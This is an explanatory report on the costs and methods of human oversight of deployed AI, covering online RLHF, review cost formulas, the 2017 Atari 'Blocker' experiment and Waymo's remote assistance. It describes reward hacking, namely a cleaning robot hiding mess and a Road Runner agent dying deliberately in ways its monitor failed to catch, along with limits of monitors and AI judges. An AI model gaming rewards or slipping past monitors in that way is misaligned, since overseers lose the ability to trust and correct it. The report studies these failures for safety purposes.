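# Live human feedback on AI outputs: correcting models in use, what it costs, and how it fits with scalable oversight

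## Live human feedback and its cost per query

Live human feedback is a judgment that a person gives while a deployed AI system is in use, and that changes the system's current output, its later outputs, or both. The person may be a bank clerk who reads a chatbot's answers before customers see them, a programmer who tells a coding assistant that it has edited the wrong file, or any user who presses a thumbs-down button. Developers also collect human ratings before they release a model, when they can decide how many to buy and when, but queries to a live system come whenever users send them. A minute of a person's attention usually costs more than the computation behind an answer, so how often to ask a person is partly a question of money.

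### One query, three uses of a correction

Suppose a customer asks a bank's chatbot whether he can get a refund of the fee for yesterday's transfer. The model drafts a reply saying yes, but the bank refunds this fee only for premium accounts, and his isn't one.

A clerk who sees the model's draft before it goes out can block or rewrite it, and the customer then gets the right answer. But this doesn't change the model, so it will probably draft the same wrong answer for the next customer, and the clerk will have to catch it again.

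A person can also correct the model after its reply has been sent. For example, a clerk might join the chat and write that refunds are for premium accounts only. The model's next reply is then based on text that includes the correction, so the rest of the conversation may go better. Some applications also keep a memory, a set of notes that the software gives the model in later sessions, and a correction saved there reaches every session that loads it. Neither method changes the model's weights, the numbers set by training that determine how it responds to any text, so the mistake can come back if the note is deleted.

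The correction can also go into a training set. The bank, or the company that supplies the model, logs the bad answer with the clerk's version, gathers many such records and updates the weights. This produces a new checkpoint, a saved version of the weights that the company can test and put into service. The update doesn't immediately help the customer who complained, but later customers may get better answers, even to questions that nobody corrected. If the clerk was wrong, they get the error too.

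"RLHF during inference" has no settled meaning and may refer to any of these. Inference is running a trained model to produce outputs. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly. Because training changes the model's weights, the phrase strictly fits only the case in which users' feedback is later used to update the model. The clerk's rewrite and the note in memory involve human feedback but no reinforcement learning.

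Developers were updating models from live use before today's chatbots existed. In 2022 a newsletter post, Interconnects' *RLHF, 'online' ML systems, and RL going mainstream*, distinguished the comments of people paid to judge outputs, which were better but scarcer, from the signals that users give by using a service. Most services trained on user signals only in batches, but ByteDance had described a recommendation system, Monolith, that kept training after deployment and periodically copied its new parameters to the live servers. Meta had also designed its chatbot BlenderBot 3 to improve from user feedback, but outsiders could not tell whether Meta had turned the updates on.

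### Ordinary RLHF and online RLHF

Ordinary RLHF has four steps.

1. The model generates two responses to each of many prompts.
2. A person compares the two and picks the better one.
3. Developers fit a reward model to the picks. This second model gives each response *Y* to a prompt *X* a score *r*, and the scores predict which response a person would choose:

$$P(Y \succ Y' \mid X) = \frac{e^{r(Y \mid X)}}{e^{r(Y \mid X)} + e^{r(Y' \mid X)}}$$

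4. The language model, which the literature calls the policy, generates new responses. The reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's weights so that high-scoring responses become more probable. A penalty usually keeps the policy near an earlier version of itself.

The formula is the Bradley-Terry model, a standard way of turning pairwise choices into scores. Two responses with equal scores are equally likely to be chosen, and a response that scores one point higher than the other is expected to be chosen about 73% of the time.

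People are needed only for the comparison step. After that, the reward model can score any number of outputs in their place for the price of computation, which makes the method affordable. However, the scores are trustworthy only for responses that resemble the ones people compared. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) tested this at Anthropic in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They split their comparisons in half, fitted a reward model to each half, and trained a policy against one model while scoring it with the other. The two models' scores agreed up to about 150,000 training samples. After that, the model used for training gave higher scores than the other, a sign of over-optimization, which is training against a proxy for quality after quality itself has stopped improving.

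Developers can fill gaps in a reward model's training data by collecting new comparisons. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines offline RLHF as training only on a preference dataset collected beforehand, and online RLHF as training during which developers can collect more. Bai and colleagues ran an early online version. Roughly once a week, for about five weeks, they put their newest models into a chat interface, where crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two responses at each turn. They added the resulting 22,000 comparisons to their earlier data, trained new reward models on the mix, and used those to train new policies. Because the policies had been trained for high scores, their responses fell in the high-scoring range, where the reward model had few examples and more would help most. RLHF also tends to make a model's outputs more alike, so the team served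 several snapshots at once to keep the data varied.

To check whether the gain came only from having more data, the team trained one policy on 44,000 comparisons from the project's first model and another on a mixture of the same size. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture. But only about a third of the mixture came from the weekly rounds. Another third came from a simpler technique, in which a model writes several answers and a reward model keeps the best. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for collecting comparisons on better models than for the weekly rounds in particular. The team noted that the training was "online" only in a loose sense, because they trained a new model in each round instead of continuing with the same one. The judges were also paid crowdworkers using a test interface rather than customers.

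In later work, *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) update the reward model and the policy after every 64 prompts. They report that their algorithm needs fewer than 20,000 choices between responses to match offline RLHF trained on 200,000. Part of this gain comes from selecting responses for comparison based on where the reward model is estimated to be unsure. Earlier online algorithms collapsed after some number of batches, which the team prevented by adding a small positive constant to each training signal. Updates can therefore run almost continuously. The evidence that this would work with people is weaker, because the choices in these experiments came from a reward model built on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real ratings. Live users skip questions, press the wrong button and have different preferences. The team also projects a thousandfold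 gain in data efficiency at a million choices, but this is an extrapolation.

Companies that buy comparisons mostly do so in rounds. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a smaller contract costs about $500,000 and might run for six weeks, with a delivery each week. Buyers should expect to throw away a good part of the early batches. Consumer applications gather cheaper data by showing users two answers to choose between or thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Lambert notes that some companies train on these signals, while others use them only to compare models. Cursor, which makes a code editor, has shortened the cycle of retraining on user behaviour to a few hours.

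### What a judgment adds to a query

For a system that consults people while it runs, the cost is simple to write down:

**added cost per query = consultation rate × minutes per judgment × wage per minute + cost of delay**

The consultation rate is the share of queries on which the system asks a person. The cost of delay is an average over all queries, including those nobody reviews.

Suppose a reviewer earns $20 an hour and spends one minute on each answer, so that each review costs 33 cents. If output is priced at $20 per million tokens (the word fragments in which AI companies bill), an answer of 1,000 tokens costs 2 cents. Reviewing every answer would then cost almost 17 times as much as generating it, and reviewing about 6% of answers would cost as much as the output tokens for all of them.

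The $20 price is a current one. The software agency Metacto lists it for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in Metacto's *Claude API Pricing 2026* (2026), a table dated October. Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* has the earlier Opus 5 at $25, and McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off* (2026) puts OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at about $30 in early July. The break-even point depends heavily on the model:

| Model | Output price per million tokens | Cost of 1,000 output tokens | Share of answers reviewed at which review costs as much |
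|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $50 | 5 cents | 15% |
| GPT-5.5 | $30 | 3 cents | 9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | $25 | 2.5 cents | 7.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $20 | 2 cents | 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $10 | 1 cent | 3% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.50 | 0.05 cents | 0.15% |

With the cheapest model, reviewing one answer in about 670 costs as much as generating the output tokens for all of them. These figures exclude input tokens, which matter when a system reads long documents before it replies. If the Opus 5.5 answer follows 10,000 tokens of input at $4 per million, input and output together cost 6 cents, and the break-even share of answers reviewed rises to 18%.

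Waiting for a reviewer can cost more than the reviewer's wage. If a customer whose time is also worth $20 an hour waits five minutes for an available reviewer, the wait costs $1.67, five times as much as the review. If 6% of queries go to a reviewer, that adds 10 cents to the average query. Correcting an answer after it is sent avoids the wait, but by then the customer has read the wrong answer. When users make the corrections themselves, the operator pays no wage, but the users spend their own time.

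Feedback that trains the model can cost less per query than live review, because one judgment can improve many later answers. A $500,000 feedback contract spread over 100 million answers costs half a cent per answer, before the cost of computation. A one-minute review of each answer would cost $33 million in total. This saving is the economic reason to update weights, and it depends on the training carrying over to queries that no person has reviewed.

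The formula also leaves out the errors that reviewers miss when they hurry. Bai and colleagues did not expect their crowdworkers to do much fact-checking, and found that the workers often preferred answers containing web links that did not work, which they could have discovered by clicking. Spending less time on each judgment lowers the cost but is likely to raise the miss rate, the share of bad outputs that the reviewer lets through.

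McKinsey estimates that human oversight makes up 70 to 75% of the variable run costs of an AI customer-service agent in banking, and tokens 20 to 25%. Variable costs are those that rise with each run. The oversight consists of checks, often carried out by risk specialists and experts in the bank's own functions. Oversight's share of the total cost is smaller, because the total also includes fixed costs such as cloud infrastructure and the data scientists who maintain the agent. McKinsey adds that token costs can be significant for work such as writing code.

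On this estimate, oversight costs roughly three to four times as much as tokens. With a 33-cent review and a 2-cent answer, the ratio reaches three at a consultation rate of 18%. For onboarding new customers, a different banking task, McKinsey expects experts to review 10 to 20% of runs. The agreement is encouraging but partly luck, since a risk expert's minute costs more than 33 cents and an onboarding run uses far more than 1,000 tokens. McKinsey's estimate also has no published data behind it, and McKinsey does not specify whether the experts check a run before or after it takes effect. McKinsey advises redesigning workflows so that fewer cases need a person and each review is simpler, which would lower the consultation rate and the minutes per review in the formula.

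A cheaper AI system can also lower the consultation rate by checking everything and passing only the suspicious cases to people. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, argues that careful human oversight of very powerful models will be too expensive to apply to every action in training, let alone in deployment. A cheap AI judge can cover the rest, but it will be less accurate and typically weaker than the system it monitors. Occasional human checks are probably enough to keep a system harmless in the average case, but they can miss the rare action that does serious damage.

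### Scalable oversight began as a cost problem

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes five practical problems behind accidents in machine learning. In one, the designers know the right objective, or can at least find out by asking a person, but the same shortage of human attention keeps them from doing so often. The paper calls this problem "scalable oversight", or "scalable supervision" in its abstract, and the first term became the name of a research field.

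"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" gives the example of a robot that cleans an office. Its designers might care about how happy the user would be after inspecting the result for a few hours. People can't spend hours on every training example, so the designers rely on quicker checks, such as whether any dirt is visible. A robot trained only on visible dirt can score well by hiding the mess under the rug. Rare cases are also difficult. The robot should throw away a stray candy wrapper but set aside a stray phone, and it can only occasionally ask people whether they have lost anything.

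Amodei and colleagues proposed semi-supervised reinforcement learning as a way to study the problem. The agent's performance counts in every episode, but it sees its reward in only a small fraction of them. Training on that fraction alone would be slow, so the aim is to use the unlabelled episodes too and learn almost as fast as if every episode had a label. In the most interesting version, the agent requests the reward where it would be most informative. It can also learn which easily obtained signals predict the true reward and when they stop doing so. For example, it might learn from a detailed inspection to trust the answer to "is the room clean?", and then learn from those answers when to trust visible dirt. They suggested starting with simple control tasks, such as balancing a pole, and showing the reward in a random 10% of episodes, which is in effect a consultation rate.

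They saw the same obstacle to having a human approve risky actions. An agent may take too many actions, or act too quickly, for a person to check each one. It then has to judge for itself which actions are dangerous, and it needs something safe to do while it waits for approval.

The meaning of "scalable oversight" has since widened. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) still presents occasional expert feedback as a way to save effort, but treats oversight of an artificial general intelligence as a safety problem, because people may be unable to tell whether the system is serving or deceiving them. Two overviews from 2023 cover both the cost of human evaluation and its reliability. *AI Alignment* (2023) lists the high cost of frequent human evaluation as one of two practical challenges behind the term. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human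 Feedback* (2023) cites limited resources and bandwidth, and adds that people can judge hard examples poorly even with perfect information and plenty of time. By 2025, some definitions no longer mentioned cost. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) describes techniques for supervising models whose capabilities or knowledge exceed the supervisor's, and *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) addresses tasks too complex for people to understand and verify directly.

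In the office-cleaning example, a few hours of inspection would be enough to judge the result, but the designers can seldom spend that long. By contrast, a reviewer who cannot follow a long proof may miss the same flaw after an hour as after a minute, so paying for more of that reviewer's time does not help. The operator needs an expert, whose time costs more, or a method such as debate or critique, in which AI systems point out flaws for the human to weigh.

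*Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* acknowledges that the consequences of an AI system's actions are hard to evaluate, and notes that many of the proposed solutions still learn from expensive evaluations of actions. If a reviewer has to read a debate before reaching a verdict, each judgment takes longer, so reviewers have to be consulted less often to keep the total cost the same.

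## A human checks every action: the 2017 Atari experiment

Live review takes the most human time when a person judges every action before it takes effect. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, tested this on AI agents learning to play Atari games. A human watched every frame for about four hours and blocked moves the team had defined as catastrophic. A classifier trained on the human's decisions then took over. The agents were primitive by today's standards, but the team measured both how much harm got through and how many hours of watching it took to prevent the rest.

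The aim was to train an agent without a single catastrophe. Ordinary reinforcement learning can't do this because an agent without prior knowledge learns to avoid a harmful action only after trying it, or a similar one, and receiving a bad reward. Saunders and colleagues defined a catastrophe as any action that the overseer finds unacceptable under all circumstances, even at the start of training. A system learning to drive, for example, may go too slowly but must not hit a pedestrian.

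### From the human to the Blocker

At each step, the human overseer sees the state of the game and the action the agent proposes. Harmless actions go through. If an action is catastrophic, the overseer replaces it with a safe one, and the agent receives a penalty instead of its usual reward. The software stores every state and proposed action, and whether the overseer blocked the action.

These records become the training data for the "Blocker", an image classifier that learns to imitate the human. The Blocker scores each proposed action and stops any that scores above a threshold. The team wanted a very low miss rate because a miss is a catastrophe, while a false alarm only slows the agent down. They started with a low threshold, which blocks too much, and raised it until the agent could learn the game. The Blocker then stays in place for as long as the agent trains.

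Two members of the team did the watching, with the games slowed down so that they could keep up. This phase lasted 4.5 hours, and the agents then trained at normal speed under the Blocker for another 12 to 24 hours. Nobody minds if an Atari character dies, so the team had to stipulate which events would count as catastrophes:

| Game | Catastrophe | What the Blocker did | Result under the Blocker |
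|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | The agent's paddle goes close to the bottom of the screen | Moved the paddle up | No catastrophes |
| Space Invaders | The agent shoots its own defensive barriers | Kept the agent's move but removed the shot | No catastrophes |
| Road Runner | The agent loses a life on Level 1 | Made the agent choose again | 0.0001 deaths per frame, against 0.005 with no oversight |

Agents with no oversight caused more than ten thousand catastrophes in each game. The Blocker prevented all of them in Pong and Space Invaders, and the agents still learned to play well. In Road Runner it cut deaths fiftyfold, from one in 200 frames to one in 10,000. At that rate, there would still be about 1,000 deaths over ten million frames.

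The Pong Blocker also worked on agents it had not been trained with. One of them had earned rewards for entering the forbidden zone, and the Blocker stopped it every time. However, this catastrophe is very easy to recognise, because the zone is just a strip of the screen.

### Why a penalty alone was not enough

The team also trained agents that were penalized for catastrophes but were not blocked from causing them after the human phase ended. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than anything the agent could gain in the rest of the game, so a catastrophe was never worth it. These agents caused far fewer catastrophes than agents with no oversight, but they never stopped causing them completely.

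In Pong, the cause was forgetting. Once an agent has learned to avoid the forbidden zone, its new experience contains no examples of entering it. Training on this experience gradually overwrites what the agent learned from the penalties, until it tries to enter the zone again and has to relearn to avoid it.

The team checked this by counting how often a Pong agent under the Blocker attempted a catastrophe. The normal agent attempted one about once in 80 episodes. Removing the randomness in its choices, so that it always picked its top-rated move, didn't reduce the attempts. Turning off learning cut the rate to a quarter of the normal agent's, and turning off both learning and randomness brought it to zero. While learning was on, the probability of a catastrophic move fluctuated between one in a billion and 30%, even after the agent had mastered the game. The Blocker therefore has to stay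 in place, because an agent that keeps training can lose a safe habit.

The Space Invaders comparison is weaker because the software limited every reward and penalty to one point, so an agent could still gain points overall after being penalized.

### Why the Blocker failed in Road Runner

In Road Runner, an agent can score more by dying at the right moment, because it then repeats part of Level 1, where points are easier to get than on Level 2. Agents are known to learn to do this. This is reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure.

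The first Blocker stopped the usual version of this trick. But the agent still explored at random, and it gained points whenever it died in a way the Blocker missed. After 16 million frames it found a way of dying that looked unlike the Blocker's training examples, and deaths rose almost to the level of an agent with no oversight. The Blocker had been trained on the behaviour of an inexperienced agent and then had to classify the actions of a much more experienced one.

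The overseers had made mistakes too. The team reviewed the 20,000 frames used to train the Blocker, spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels, and trained it again. This cut the death rate by a factor of 20, to the 0.0001 in the table. The team could make this correction only because thousands of deaths in a video game do no harm.

### The labour cost of rare catastrophes

Saunders and colleagues estimate the time that a human must spend watching as

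$$C = t_{\text{human}} \times \rho \times N_{\text{cat}}$$

Here *t*<sub>human</sub> is the human's time per observation, *N*<sub>cat</sub> is the number of catastrophic examples the Blocker needs, and *ρ* is the number of observations the human must check to find one. In Pong, each observation took 0.8 seconds, one in 166 was catastrophic, and 120 catastrophic examples were enough. Multiplying these gives about 15,900 seconds, or 4.4 hours.

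The human's time grows in inverse proportion to how often the agent attempts a catastrophe. If attempts become ten times rarer, the human has to watch for ten times as long to collect the same 120 examples. With Pong's other figures unchanged, and a wage of $20 an hour as in the earlier examples, the cost grows like this:

| Share of actions that are catastrophic | Hours of watching | Wages |
|---|---|---|
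| 1 in 166 | 4.4 | $90 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 27 | $530 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 267 | $5,300 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2,667 | $53,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 26,667 | $530,000 |

The fourth row is close to a real case. Once the Pong agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, it tried to enter the zone only about once in 100,000 frames. If the team had started with an agent that behaved this well, the human would have had to watch around the clock for 110 days to teach the Blocker one very simple rule. Building a Blocker therefore takes more human time when the agent is better behaved, though an operator may still want one in case the good behaviour doesn't carry over to a new setting.

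Keeping the number of examples at 120, as the table does, is also optimistic. An agent can die in more ways in Road Runner than it can enter the zone in Pong, and the examples from 4.5 hours of Road Runner were not enough.

Some catastrophes are rare because the agent takes a long time to reach the places where they can happen. In Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms, the character can die by walking off a ledge. Saunders and colleagues estimated that agents of the time might need 100 million frames to reach every room with a ledge, and that a person would need at least a year to watch all those frames. At Pong's rate of 0.8 seconds per frame, watching them would take two and a half years without a break.

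Handing over to a Blocker still saves a lot of time when it works. In a short conference version of the paper, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2018) compare four hours of labelling in Space Invaders with 125 hours to oversee all of training. At their stated rate of 40,000 frames in four hours, overseeing the 5 million frames of training would take 500 hours. The 125-hour and 500-hour figures agree if each labelled frame stands for four frames of play, which fits the agent's settings.

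### When a person can still step in

The scheme has two preconditions. First, events must move slowly enough for a person to interrupt them. Saunders and colleagues could slow their games down, but this isn't possible with traffic, and slowing down a computer task may make learning take too long. In *Q&A with William Saunders* (2020), he said that even safety drivers in self-driving cars can find it hard to notice a problem and react in time.

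The second precondition is that the overseer can recognise the harm just before it happens and still prevent it. Saunders and colleagues call such catastrophes "locally avoidable". A Pong paddle that is about to enter the forbidden zone can move up. Losing a point in Pong often can't be prevented at the last second, because the decisive mistake may have come hundreds of frames earlier. The team used only locally avoidable catastrophes, so the overseers needed no skill at the games. An offensive chatbot reply also meets both conditions, since a person can read it before it goes out. A bad early decision in a long project may not, because it can look harmless when the overseer approves it.

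Most of the team's proposed remedies would reduce a term in the formula for human time. A classifier that learns from fewer examples would reduce *N*<sub>cat</sub>, and so might explanations from the overseer of what made an action catastrophic. An agent that seeks out catastrophes early, while the human is watching, would lower *ρ*. The team did something like this in Space Invaders. After a few penalties, the agent stayed at the left edge of the screen and stopped going near the other barriers, so collecting examples there would have taken an estimated 70 hours. The team fixed this by starting some episodes in the middle or on the right. Faster-learning agents have a mixed effect because they reach all parts of a game sooner but also stop attempting catastrophes sooner.

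Another remedy is to call the human only when the agent approaches danger or an unfamiliar situation. The software that decides when to call must then recognize every new kind of catastrophe, so it takes on some of the difficulty the Blocker faced. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies this problem mathematically. At each step the agent either acts or asks a mentor what to do, and its overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is the product of its chances at each step. An agent whose every action is 99.99% safe therefore has only a 37% chance of getting through 10,000 actions without a catastrophe.

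Plaut and colleagues assume that what the mentor would do in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. Even so, they prove that in the worst case an agent must either keep asking the mentor for help at a steady rate or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. If the mentor's behaviour follows a rule from a known class that is simple enough to learn, however, the agent can, over a long enough period, become almost as safe as the mentor while asking on a share of steps that falls towards zero. Avoiding Pong's forbidden zone looks like a rule of this kind, but for most real harms nobody knows whether the condition holds.

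### Later attempts to replace the overseer

*Look Before You Leap* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) addresses harms that a last-second correction can't prevent. The agent learns a model of how its surroundings respond to its actions. Before each move, it uses the model to simulate up to ten steps ahead, and a Blocker checks the simulated states for danger. If the Blocker finds any, a planner chooses a different move. In one task, a puck brakes slowly, so it must start slowing down well before it reaches an obstacle.

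Without the lookahead, their version of the 2017 scheme worked only on the task where the puck could stop at once, and failed on the other four. Adding the lookahead reduced catastrophes on all five tasks, but brought them close to zero only in the two simple puck tasks. Someone also has to know each task well enough to choose how far ahead to look.

A person had to watch the agent for three to five hours. The researchers kept this time short by hiding the penalties from the agent during this phase, so that it kept heading into obstacles, and by sometimes starting the agent next to one. Both methods are safe in a simulation, but with a real machine they would mean deliberately keeping it dangerous while relying on a person to stop it from doing harm.

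In 2026 two related studies tried to automate the human's role in training a real robot arm. One of them, *UniIntervene* (Deng, Gao and colleagues, 2026), built a module that takes over when the robot stops making progress. Over five tasks, the module cut the share of steps under human control from 34.3% to 14.6% and raised the success rate from 81% to 88%. It mainly replaces the help humans give when the robot behaves unproductively, not their work in preventing accidents.

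In October, *UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reduced the human share of control much further, on a partly different set of tasks. Humans controlled 0.77% of steps, and the success rate was 89.67%. When an operator made the corrections, those figures were 54.03% and 83.67%. Two automated helpers made most of the corrections. One steers the arm back towards a successful demonstration, and the other runs a program of movements suited to the task. When the team removed that program on two tasks, the success rate fell to zero on both, so the low human share depends on helpers that someone has to prepare.

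A person also stayed ready to take over for safety, and the 0.77% excludes time spent only watching. Lin and colleagues measured success and human control rather than accidents, so their result can't be compared with the zero catastrophes in Pong. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, a 2026 survey, compares interventions started by an operator with those started by learned triggers, and finds no proof that either method catches every unsafe state.

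In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) recorded 20 people doing 400 web tasks with an AI agent, and trained language models to predict whether the user would intervene in each action the agent proposed. The training improved prediction accuracy by 61 to 63% over the original models. But these users stepped in for everyday reasons, such as a wrong click or an unstated preference. About one step in eight in the data was an intervention, so the roughly 4,200 recorded actions provided many examples. A harm that occurs once in 100,000 actions would probably not have appeared in the recordings.

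## The machine asks for help: Waymo's remote assistance

At Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, the driving software sends a question to a remote worker when it meets something ambiguous. Overseers watched the Atari agents continuously, but nobody watches Waymo's cars that way, so this method takes far less human time. For it to work, the software has to send questions at the right moments, a worker has to be free, and the worker has to give the right answer.

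### What happens when a car asks

Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) gives the example of a construction site where traffic cones stand in an unusual pattern. The car sends a worker a question about which lane the cones are meant to close. The worker sees live video from the car's outside cameras and a 3D picture of what the software has detected, and can rewind the video to see what led up to the question. The worker can then mark a lane as closed, ask the car to use a particular lane or, in the hardest cases, propose a path.

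The software stays in control while it waits for an answer, and it can reject the advice. In a February 2026 letter to US Senator Edward Markey, Waymo's head of operations describes a car that delayed taking a proposed path because a cyclist was about to enter it (McNamara, 2026). He writes that a car may ask for help as an extra safeguard even when it could confidently proceed, and that the software resolves the vast majority of its requests before an agent answers. Agents take seconds on average to answer, then return to a common pool to take the next request from any car. Some requests are as simple as checking whether the car is clean.

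Agents don't help cars avoid collisions, because an answer would come too late, and they don't drive the cars. Waymo has a tool that lets specially trained staff move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 miles per hour, but McNamara writes that nobody has used it outside training. Other companies have similar arrangements. At Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, a truck that gets no answer should make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway, according to Interiano (2026) in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*.

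### Human time per ride

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any given time in February 2026. The fleet had 3,000 vehicles, which provided over 400,000 rides and drove over four million miles a week. This works out at about 43 vehicles per agent. Seventy agents working around the clock provide 705,600 minutes a week, so the human time per ride is at most

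$$\frac{70 \times 7 \times 24 \times 60}{400{,}000} \approx 1.8 \text{ minutes}$$

At the $20 an hour used in the earlier examples, 1.8 minutes costs about 59 cents. Waymo probably pays less, since about half of its agents work in the Philippines.

The 1.8 minutes includes all the time agents are on duty, even when they are waiting for a request, so they spend less time than that helping cars. It covers the Event Response Team, senior agents in the United States who deal with collisions and the police, but not supervisors, the roadside crews who fetch stuck cars, or the engineers who improve the software so that it needs less help. Keeping 70 posts filled day and night would take about 300 people working 40 hours a week.

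The fleet has grown since February. In October, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) put it at roughly 4,000 cars, citing a report by the news site Semafor. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports about 357,000 rides a week in September in California alone. Neither article gives an updated number of agents. At February's ratio of agents to cars, the planned fleet of 20,000 would need about 470 agents on duty, though McNamara writes that requests per mile have been falling and that Waymo expects the decline to continue.

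These staffing figures aren't enough to work out how often a car asks for help. If agents spent 30 seconds on each request, they could handle about 1.8 requests per ride while idle half the time, or about one request for every three rides while idle 90% of the time. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that all seven companies Markey asked for the actual frequency refused to disclose it. Waymo called its figures trade secrets and argued that the raw number of requests reveals little about how well the software performs, because the cars resolve most of them alone. That is a reason to publish both the number of requests and the number that a person answered. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* reported that after the inquiry, Markey asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration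 to investigate and began work on legislation.

Markey's office was also concerned about latency, the time a signal takes to travel between car and agent. Waymo's median one-way delay was 150 milliseconds for agents in the United States and 250 for those overseas, so a question and its answer spend about 0.2 seconds longer in transit when the agent is overseas. That extra delay could be dangerous if the agent were steering, and Markey's office cites research suggesting that remote driving can become unsafe at 300 milliseconds. No research or federal standard sets a limit for remote advice. When an agent takes ten seconds to study a scene and reply, another 0.2 seconds matters little. Markey had also asked for the worst delays, which Waymo's letter doesn't give. May Mobility, another of the seven companies, reported a typical delay of 100 to 140 milliseconds but a worst case of 500.

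### When asking is worth the cost

A car should ask for help if the expected loss from acting alone is greater than the cost of asking:

$$p \times L > c + d$$

Here *p* is the probability that the car's own choice is wrong, *L* is the loss if it is, *c* is the cost of the agent's time, and *d* is the cost of the delay. The terms on the right are the costs of one consultation in the general formula for human input.

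Suppose the software estimates a 2% chance that it has misread the cones, and a mistake would cost $200 in traffic delays and a visit from a roadside crew. The expected loss if the car acts alone is then $4. Thirty seconds of an agent's time costs 17 cents at $20 an hour. If the passenger and three drivers behind the car also wait 30 seconds, and their time is worth as much as the agent's, the delay costs another 67 cents. Asking costs about 83 cents in total, so the car should ask. It should act alone only if the chance of a mistake is below about 0.4%.

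The calculation is only as good as the estimate of *p*. A system is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often it turns out to be right. Among all the decisions to which it gives a 2% chance of error, about 2% should be wrong. In the example, poor calibration leads to the wrong decision in both directions:

| Estimated chance of error | True chance of error | What the car does | Expected cost | Expected cost of the other choice |
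|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | Asks | $0.83 | $4.00 |
| 0.2% | 3% | Acts alone | $6.00 | $0.83 |
| 2% | 0.1% | Asks | $0.83 | $0.20 |

In the second row, the software is overconfident, and the car makes a choice that costs seven times as much as requesting help. Overconfidence is also hard to detect from the requests, because the car sends none in those cases. Someone has to check decisions that the car made alone, for example a random sample. The third row shows the opposite error, a needless request. This wastes only 63 cents here, but it also occupies an agent whom another car may need.

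Calibration is hardest to check when mistakes are most expensive. If a mistake would cost $1 million instead of $200, the car should ask whenever the chance of error is above about one in 1.2 million. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below that, Waymo would need about 3.6 million similar decisions without a mistake. If such situations are rare enough for people to handle and easy enough for the car to recognise, it can ask every time and doesn't need the estimate.

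### When the person is wrong

The rule above assumes that the agent's answer is always right. On January 12, 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and stop arms extended. The car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent replied "No", and the car drove past the bus. This account is preliminary and comes from the National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). There was no crash, and five other vehicles also passed the bus.

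Markey's office cites the case as evidence against the companies' assurance that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. It asks whether the agent had a US driving licence or was looking at outdated information. The NTSB says the agent was in Novi, Michigan, so overseas staff did not make the error. The NTSB does not say why the agent answered "No".

The case shows a limit to the car's ability to reject advice. The software can refuse a path that leads into a cyclist because it can detect the cyclist. But the car in Austin asked about the fact it needed to judge whether driving on was safe, so once it accepted the "No", it had no reason to stay put. A second agent judging the scene independently could have caught the error, at twice the cost in wages.

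The ask-or-act rule can allow for human error:

$$(p - h) \times L > c + d$$

Here *h* is the probability that the car makes the wrong choice after getting advice. In the example with the cones, asking is still worthwhile if *h* is 1%, because it costs 83 cents and reduces the expected loss by $2, but it isn't worthwhile if *h* is 1.6%. If the agent is wrong more often than the car, asking increases the expected loss, even when it's free.

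"Learning to defer" means training a system to hand a case to a person when the person is likely to do better. The system has to estimate both its own chance of error and the person's, since some cases that are hard for a machine are also hard for people. The training data should therefore contain the machine's choice, the person's choice and the correct answer for the same cases. A company's request logs are a biased sample, because they contain human answers only for cases where the system asked for help. People's error rates can also change, for example when a long queue makes them hurry.

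Language models face the same problem. A developer can measure a model's confidence from the probabilities it assigns to its words, or ask it for a percentage, but has to check either measure against graded answers before using it to decide when to call a person. Guo and colleagues predicted when users of web agents would step in. Such predictions could help to time a request, but a user who steps in isn't necessarily right. The guarantee that Plaut and colleagues proved also takes the mentor's behaviour as the standard. Neither approach would have protected the car in Austin from a wrong answer.

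### Too many requests at once

The 70 agents can cover more cars by sharing requests. Suppose each agent is busy half the time. If each looked after 43 cars alone, about half of all requests would arrive while the agent was helping another car. If all 70 share the work, a standard queueing formula gives a chance of less than one in a million that a request has to wait, because dozens of agents will be free even when a few cars need help at once.

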